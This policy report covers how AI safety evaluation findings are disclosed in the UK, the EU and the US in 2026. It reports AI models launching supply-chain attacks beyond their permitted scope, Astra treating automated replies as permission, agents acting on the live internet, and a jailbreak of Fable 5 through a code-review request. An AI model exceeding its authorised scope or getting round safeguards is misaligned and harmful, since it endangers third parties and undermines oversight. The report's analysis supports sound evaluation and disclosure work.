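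Anthropic reduced the danger of publication by limiting access to its Mythos model. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* explains that the company set up Project Glasswing to give some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing weaknesses that Mythos could find. This applies the logic of coordinated disclosure to a model's capability. Everyone with a vulnerable network has to make repairs, and an evaluator can't warn them all privately. Anthropic could instead delay general access to the model while UK AISI published the warning.

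The approach only works while other developers lack the same capability. UK AISI published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two successes and three is no evidence that either model was better. Within a month, defenders had learned that models from two companies had this capability.

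### GPT-6 Astra's behaviour outside its instructions

In September, UK AISI reported a different kind of finding, about what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test, in which the institute gave Astra a security task in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

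The rates for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, the gap would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Other features of the test make the result harder to interpret. Astra often sent a request for permission before attacking and received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning identified the reply as probably automated. The two older models never requested permission. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

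UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on the real internet. The cyber classifiers designed to block this behaviour were also off during the tests, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often the released product would behave this way.

The institute had recently seen such behaviour outside a simulation. In August, UK AISI disclosed an incident from a cyber test that covered seven models and 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs on 28 July, and had targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as responsible for most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI wrote that the institute had not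 explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. UK AISI had itself identified this as a possible cause, so it published an adverse finding about its own methods as well as the models.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra suggested the opposite result. The company said that in one test Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

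OpenAI and UK AISI could both be right, because they ran different tests and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. But Socket points out that OpenAI left the less flattering outside findings out of the announcement and put them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety document dated 3 September. A customer who read only the announcement would have seen only the more favorable results. Anyone who read the system card could learn about the simulated attacks on release day, 25 days before UK AISI published its own report.

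This behaviour is harder to repair than a flaw in a filter. OpenAI can retrain the model, but it would need further tests to learn whether the tendency had gone or the model had become better at recognising the test. It can also keep the model in a closed environment and monitor it. UK AISI suggested that both measures may be necessary and warned that they could become less reliable as models improve. Because the problem has no clear end date, an evaluator that waits for a repair before publishing could wait indefinitely.

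### The hardened network

UK AISI's next test removed some of the weaknesses of the April one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra gained control of the target in all 11 of its completed runs, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

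UK AISI disclosed that a mistake in its set-up let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking in from outside. The network also had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were disabled. But the institute expected more money, better software or human guidance to improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports. The results are a reasonable lower bound on how well the models solve technical problems, but they don't show how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

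The Straits Times reported that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, which could give readers who saw only the news coverage an exaggerated idea of its speed. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five-hour figure must come from one of its faster runs. UK AISI published enough detail for a journalist or security manager to find the more typical figure.

### Who influenced the reports

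The public record doesn't show a developer changing the wording of a UK AISI report or delaying its publication. The September report on Astra is some evidence against a developer veto, since OpenAI had good commercial reasons to dislike it. However, the institutes and companies have not published the terms on which developers review drafts, so such influence could easily go unnoticed.

The developers' control over access is easier to see. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The institute could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. UK AISI depends on developers for early access, which could also make it reluctant to offend them.

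A legal duty to submit models would reduce this dependence. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology minister, told The Times that the government intended to make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory, according to Transformer. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that UK AISI had again received access to major American models before release. It also quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, as saying that the government's latest plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

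Ministers may influence timing too. The government shared the Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before he spoke about AI on 30 November, the day before publication, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber. Early briefing is normal in staged disclosure, and there is no evidence that anyone held the report back for the speech. But by then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks and GPT-6 Astra for almost three months. Without test dates, outsiders can't judge how much of that delay was necessary.

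### Do the reports help attackers or warn defenders?

An attacker could learn from these reports which model to try, and also that it is worth persisting, because UK AISI's April results showed that Mythos Preview got further as it used more tokens. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, discusses the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from that result that securing a system requires its owner to spend more on finding weaknesses than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The published results therefore give both attackers and defenders a reason to spend more.

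Neither lesson gives an attacker a working method, and both are available elsewhere. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. A criminal with access to several models can compare them in an afternoon. The versions UK AISI tested often lacked safeguards that an ordinary user would have to get past.

*AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's 2026 review by the technology trade association techUK, reports that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attacks among the 337 incidents the agency examined exploited familiar weaknesses. This suggests that attackers didn't need ideas from evaluations. But the NCSC wasn't measuring the effect of publication, so a report could still have led some attackers to choose a better model.

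The evidence that the reports reached defenders is more direct. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the business secretary, used UK AISI's findings on Mythos in an open letter urging company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. In December, the NCSC published advice alongside the Zero Energy results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC told organisations to take services off the internet where possible, repair weaknesses "within hours, not days", and disconnect old systems they could no longer maintain.

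Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The findings gave organisations a reason to act on it sooner, and the NCSC said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. A security manager can use that statement to argue for a larger budget. Organisations received the warning, but nobody has measured how many changed anything, so its benefit is uncertain.

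Outsiders also used the reports to check developers' claims. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities to attract attention. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence to assess whether the model was a large advance. This assessment would be much weaker if all the evidence came from the company selling the model.

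The case for publishing the verdict, scores and caveats from these cyber findings is stronger than the case for withholding them. The case for publishing would be weaker if a developer released the same model with a serious safeguard flaw still unrepaired. An attacker could then learn from the capability report that the model was worth the effort, and from the flaw report how to get past its refusals. The evaluator can prevent this by publishing the capability result on time and withholding the details of the flaw until the developer repairs it or the deadline passes.

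## The European Union's confidentiality rules for model evaluations

Developers could have refused the tests in the British and American cases so far, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to evaluate the most capable models on the market. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to these models and run its own tests. The results go mainly to officials, who must keep much of what they receive confidential.

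### What developers must do before release

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties.

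These rules have been compulsory since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts all versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, so a product launched under a new name in 2026 could still fall within that grace period. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

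A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. A signatory first writes a framework, its general plan for finding and controlling severe risks. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework is finished, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

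The signatory must then carry out a full risk assessment before release. Under the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), it can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own stated criteria, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The signatory doesn't need an official's approval to release the model.

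Before release, the signatory also prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the results of the risk assessment and explains in detail why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must cover the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold and whether independent evaluators influenced the decision. After an adverse finding, an official would most want to read these passages, because they explain why the developer still went ahead with the release.

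Developers prepare this report for models that they intend to put on the market. If a company abandons a model because of a very bad test result, it has no launch to report on and might never disclose the most alarming finding. The Commission would probably know about the model from the earlier notification and could request documents using the power described in the European Commission's *Article 91*, but it would first need a reason to ask. A company that kept the model for internal use might still have to submit a report, since the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if a service sold in the EU depends on it.

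### What signatories publish

Signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Even then, they don't have to publish if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", which broadly means it poses no more risk than a suitable reference model.

An adverse finding meets this condition if companies that build on the model need to know about the weakness to protect their customers, because publication then reduces the risk. It does not if the summary would mainly tell attackers where to look. The developer is the first to judge which case applies, and has a commercial reason to withhold the finding. A rule requiring developers to publish a one-line verdict for every model would give them less room to do so.

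The Code gives outside evaluators stronger protection. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. "Similarly safe or safer" models are again exempt. According to the European Commission's text, signatories can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following the signatory's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure can't let the signatory delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

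Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to the 45 days that the CERT Coordination Center usually allows for software flaws. The limit applies to what outsiders find after release and doesn't oblige a developer to publish its own pre-release test results.

### How the Commission can test a model

The Commission doesn't have to test any model, before or after release. The European Commission's *Article 92* currently lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if documents alone haven't settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. Before either kind of evaluation, the AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also start with a "structured dialogue", in which it questions the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

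If the Commission then requests access, the developer must provide it or risk a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI has no comparable power, so Anthropic was able to withhold Mythos 5.1 from it before release.

One likely reason to investigate is an alert from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* gives 1 June 2026 as the date the Commission appointed them. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but it can't demand a repair. The panel must give the facts and its reasons in the alert. The Commission informs the Board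 before acting, but nobody has to tell the public that the alert exists.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for tests and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2, the Commission can request ordinary access through a programming interface, and also access to the source code, the trained parameters and the computers that host the model. It can request every level of access that the developer's employees have. In the 2024 tests, by contrast, the institutes worked with whatever access the companies had agreed to give.

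The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect their integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the logs might prepare for those exact tests or work out what the Commission suspected. Without logs, however, the developer has no record of its own to check the Commission's work against. The errors in the 2024 reports suggest that such checks matter, so the Commission would need to keep good records and show the relevant ones to the developer later.

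Article 3 of the regulation sets independence and confidentiality rules for outside experts the Commission appoints. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their information security and consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect business secrets. An expert who breaks a safeguard while working for the Commission must therefore keep the confidential details secret, while one who finds the same flaw on their own initiative can usually publish it after 30 business days.

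### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces in full, sets the basic rule on secrecy. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. When handling the information they obtain, they must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, source code, investigations, legal proceedings, national security and classified material. They can request only strictly necessary data, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

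The duty to delete protects developers against leaks, but it also limits later scrutiny. If the Commission deletes the raw transcripts when a case ends, a researcher who questions the result two years later may be unable to check it. The public would then depend on whatever summary the Commission had kept.

Article 78 requires officials to protect particular interests when handling information they obtain, but it isn't a general ban on publishing conclusions. Once a model is on sale, a statement that "the model's cyber safeguards failed our test" needn't contain any of the developer's secrets. Before release, the developer could argue more plausibly that the statement reveals confidential business information, such as the existence of an unannounced product. The Commission could also withhold the statement to protect an unfinished investigation.

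In Mishcon de Reya's text, the confidentiality rules don't apply to the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects, among others, people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the public interest. The rules also don't affect the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission can therefore warn hospitals or power companies about a dangerous flaw, but the text doesn't specify when it must do so.

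The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. UK AISI and CAISI, the two institutes with the most relevant experience, are not regulators, so they might be unable to receive a confidential EU finding this way. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other countries because it will receive information that few others have.

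### From a finding to a fine

If the Commission suspects a breach of the Act, it can open formal proceedings that may end in a fine. If a risk is urgent, Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation allows it to impose interim measures on a developer without waiting for those proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. To impose them, the Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and an apparent infringement of the Act.

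In 2024, the institutes could only have asked OpenAI to delay o1. The Commission could order a delay if it learned of the danger in time. If the order came after an open-weight model was released, it would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

Once the Commission reaches preliminary findings, it sends them to the developer, which has at least 21 days to reply. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file under Article 8 only after receiving these findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's confidential information removed. Named lawyers, economists and technical experts who don't work for the developer can see the documents without redactions, but they can't pass on what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents from them too.

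These redactions may protect other parties' information from the developer, rather than the developer's own secrets. A rival might have explained how its safeguards work, or a customer might have reported an attack on its systems. The outside advisers can test that evidence on the developer's behalf without showing it to the developer. But they can't see internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel, unless the Commission chooses to disclose information it needs to prove the infringement.

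Article 9 lets the Commission set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version of the document and describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can also disclose information if it rejects the claim of secrecy, or if the information is secret but an overriding interest favours disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still issue a reasoned decision to disclose, but it must wait at least another week after notifying the company.

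Article 9 doesn't limit the "overriding interest" override to the developer's defence, and the phrase might suggest a power to publish in the public interest. But a court might read it more narrowly, because the European Commission's stated reasons for the regulation describe weighing disclosure against harm so that an accused developer can defend itself. Article 9 also covers documents obtained for formal proceedings, which an ordinary evaluation may never reach.

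### One adverse finding from discovery to decision

Suppose a company has signed the Code and plans to release a hosted model in March. In January, its staff discover that the model can guide a beginner through an attack on an electric utility's control systems. The company adds a filter, repeats its tests and decides that the risk is now acceptable. At this stage, only the company and any evaluators it hired know about the finding.

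The AI Office learns about the result from the Model Report, which should also describe the filter and the company's reasons for going ahead. The AI Office can ask questions, but the company doesn't need its permission to launch. If the company decides that a public summary is needed to reduce the risk, customers might learn that the model required an extra safeguard, but probably not how close the unfiltered model came to helping with a real attack.

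In April, an independent evaluator gets past the filter and tells the company. The evaluator would normally be free to publish by the end of May, but agrees to wait after the company argues that a proper repair will take until autumn and that publication would materially increase the risk. The evaluator also informs a member of the scientific panel, which sends an alert to the AI Office. The AI Office tells the Board, so representatives of the member states learn of the flaw before the company's customers do.

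In June, the Commission requests access to the model. It must tell the company the purpose and reasons for the request, but it can hide the individual tests by having the logs switched off. Its experts confirm that the flaw remains. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order the company to stop offering the model, and nobody would have to tell users why.

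The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the company in October. The company's managers see a redacted version of the Commission's evidence, but the company's outside advisers can see much more. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company learns the amount and the reasons, and the Board also receives information about the fine.

| Stage | Who newly learns of the finding | What the public learns |
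|---|---|---|
| Company's test, January | Company staff and any hired evaluators | Nothing |
| Model Report, by the March release | AI Office | A summary, if needed to reduce risk |
| Outside test, April | Independent evaluator | The evaluator's account, normally by the end of May |
| Panel alert, May | Scientific panel and AI Board | Nothing required |
| Commission's test, June | Appointed experts | Nothing required, though a warning is possible |
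| Preliminary findings, October | Company's outside advisers | Nothing required |
| Fine | Nobody new, necessarily | Nothing required |

The independent evaluator is the person most likely to inform the public, but in this example the evaluator stays quiet because of the company's argument for delay. Delaying publication of the attack method might be justified, but the evaluator could still offer to report on time that the filter failed.

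### Publication and requests for documents

Neither the European Commission's regulation nor Articles 90 and 92 of the Act impose a duty to publish an evaluation result, an interim measure or a fine. The 2024 text of Article 101 provides for the Commission to inform the Board, but not the public, about fines. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions and any penalties they impose.

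The Commission can still choose to publish. The regulation allows it to ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential, and it would need this information to prepare a public version. It regularly announces fines in competition cases and would probably announce a large one against an AI company too. It would have much less reason to announce anything if an evaluation ended in a private warning and a quick fix.

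Because the Commission has this choice, it could have evaluated models since August 2026 without announcing it. It might have found no problems, or found problems that developers then fixed. The Commission could remove some of this uncertainty without exposing anyone's secrets by publishing how many evaluations it completes each year and how many led to changes.

Anyone who lives in the EU, and any EU citizen elsewhere, can request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public access law, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and can extend that by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the person can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

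The law has exceptions that would cover much of an evaluation. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and no competing public interest can override this. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A similar exception protects decisions it has not yet made. When only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission should release the rest.

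Someone requesting documents about the hypothetical model would probably not obtain the attack prompts or transcripts, because they raise security concerns. Before release, the requester might not even get confirmation that the model exists. The requester would have the best chance with documents that reveal little about the attack or the product, such as the date of an evaluation, its general subject, a list of documents or a redacted final decision. The requester could also argue that customers have an overriding interest in knowing whether a safeguard failed, particularly after it has been repaired.

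Timing would also affect the outcome. In competition and state aid cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume that disclosing an investigation file would cause harm, without examining each document. They reasoned that broad public access would undermine the stricter rules on who can see the file. Article 8 sets similarly strict rules for AI cases, so the Commission has a good argument for the same presumption. A member of the public would find that presumption hard to overcome while a case was open, and perhaps afterwards.

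### Does secrecy weaken oversight?

Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that companies can use trade secrecy to obstruct the authorities as well as the public. He says Article 78 puts the burden on regulators to justify their requests, while a company may need to do little more than assert that information is confidential. A regulator could then spend months arguing over access while the model stayed on sale. Gauci wants companies to prove within 30 days that disclosure would cause specific harm.

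Gauci's best legal support is the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. By his account, the company couldn't refuse outright to explain an automated decision by calling its method a trade secret. A court or authority had to weigh the interests in each case. But the case concerned a person's right to understand a decision about them. Someone who wants to read a model's test results has no comparable personal right, so the judgment supports publication less strongly than it supports a regulator's access.

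Gauci wrote a year before the implementing regulation, which addresses part of his criticism. The Commission can now specify the access it needs, set deadlines for secrecy claims and disregard claims that a company doesn't justify. Outside advisers can inspect confidential evidence under controlled conditions, much as he recommended. Gauci also quotes a phrase from Article 78, that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, which isn't in the adopted text. The article does, however, list effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect.

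Gauci also distinguishes between giving information to a regulator in confidence and giving it to the public. Trade secrecy doesn't stop a regulator with full access from finding a problem, but it can stop outsiders from noticing a problem the regulator has missed. That makes the AI Office's expertise more important. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the Office lacked the capacity to track new developments and called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

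The usual argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell regulators more if they trust them to keep secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* says Article 78 is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation". The recital refers to cooperation between authorities, but the same reasoning applies to developers. A company that has just found an alarming capability might phone the AI Office that afternoon if the call is confidential, but otherwise spend a week consulting its lawyers.

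This is a good argument for protecting early and informal contacts, which the Commission can't easily compel. The Commission's answers on the Act encourage developers to cooperate informally while they are still training a model, when a warning would be most useful. The argument is weaker for an evaluation under Article 92, because the developer must provide access whether or not it trusts the Commission. The developer could still respond slowly or interpret requests narrowly, but it would risk a fine.

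Nobody has measured how much more developers share when they expect secrecy. British and American experience gives some reason to doubt that publishing a verdict would end cooperation. Anthropic kept working with both countries' institutes in 2025 after their adverse finding on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, though this is only one company and the institutes had kept their most sensitive methods private. The Commission could offer a similar arrangement, keeping source code, attack methods and informal warnings confidential but publishing the verdict once a compulsory evaluation is complete and any urgent repair is in place.

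## The unpublished US federal review of 2026

In 2026, the US government set up a review of new AI models and kept its rules secret. The European Commission may also keep much of an evaluation secret, but the rules it works under are public. Developers submit their models to the US review voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results. The only compulsory measure came in June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers and Anthropic withdrew two models over a reported flaw in a safeguard.

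### CAISI's agreements and the deleted announcement

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships, which began with the 2024 agreements. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all safeguards removed so that it can measure what the model itself can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

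CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. It didn't name those models or describe any results. Outsiders can't tell whether the models were unfinished or the developers held them back because of what CAISI found. As with the EU's evaluations, legislators would have learned more from the number of adverse findings and repairs than from the total.

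The Commerce Department took the announcement down within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. News of the agreements had already been out for six days, so the removal couldn't keep them secret, and it drew more attention to them.

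A likely explanation emerged in June, when Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The same people said officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the instruction mainly affected what outsiders could see.

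### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

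The agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for sharing them with customers or the public. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that the agencies don't have to give Congress even an unclassified summary. She adds that a developer's own staff might not learn the results if they lack security clearance. This could be a problem if the engineers who maintain a safeguard can't find out how it failed.

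The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to better secure critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the période as 30 days before public release. The order staggers access to the model, not disclosure of test results. A power company with early access could use the model to look for weaknesses in its own network without ever seeing the government's evaluation.

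The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also states that its section on these models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted on an adverse finding under a different power. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June to make the capabilities of its Mythos 5 model available to the public, with safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

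The flaw came to light only after the launch. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that they said gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, the normal first step in coordinated disclosure. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and this warning from a private company led to the suspension.

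On 12 June, the administration told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said officials gave no further details. The written directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm, barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone.

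Fable's shutdown probably took longer than the 90-minute deadline. Axios reported that users lost access by about 10 pm, which could be more than four hours after the letter arrived. The *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the review's secrecy, instead describes a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes.

### What the government had found

The Commerce Department gave no specific reason in its letter, so the first public description of the flaw came from Anthropic. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable identified a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

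Anthropic had a strong interest in making the flaw sound minor, but outside cybersecurity experts gave it some support. They wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Because the results were unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell whether they contradicted the experts.

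Fortune relayed a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor cited unnamed sources and didn't know what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

These accounts would justify very different responses. If other models could do the same things, suspending Fable protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could use one of those instead. If a hostile group was using a capability that only Fable had, the government had good reason to shut the model down before explaining why, though it would still have needed to explain eventually.

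### What the public learned during the suspension

The government restored access in stages. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Anthropic in a letter that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bloomberg News saw the letter, and Fortune reported it. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that there were around 100 of these organisations, which Anthropic said operated and defended critical infrastructure. According to Protect Democracy, neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them became public.

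The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Customers couldn't tell from these commitments about future conduct whether the original jailbreak still worked.

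| Date | Event | What users and the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | Anthropic's account of the safeguards |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic and the White House about the jailbreak | Nothing |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models | Anthropic's description of the flaw |
| 13–18 June | Officials and Anthropic hold talks | Amazon's role, from news reports |
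| By 27 June | Selected partners regain Mythos 5 | That the talks had made "significant progress" |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The general terms, from a letter seen by Reuters |

Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. He could have meant anything from a better filter to a political understanding.

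The suspension was an unusually safe time to publish a general account of the finding. Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable while it was offline, and Anthropic had already described the basic method on the first evening. The exact prompts were more sensitive, because they might have worked on other companies' models or on Fable after its return. The government could have withheld the prompts and still published a short verdict on what its own tests found, how Fable compared with its competitors, and whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

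Such an explanation would also have helped companies that find flaws in the future. After Amazon reported a problem, a business partner lost its two most advanced products for over two weeks. The next company to find a jailbreak can't tell how serious it must be to trigger the same response, and may decide to keep quiet. There is no evidence that any company has kept quiet, but private reporting depends on people being able to predict the consequences.

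### A framework for selected companies

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their early-August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that it was complete but declined to reveal its contents. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, which cites Axios, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that the White House had previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies.

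CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". The US and British governments both examined the model, but only the British government, through UK AISI, published figures.

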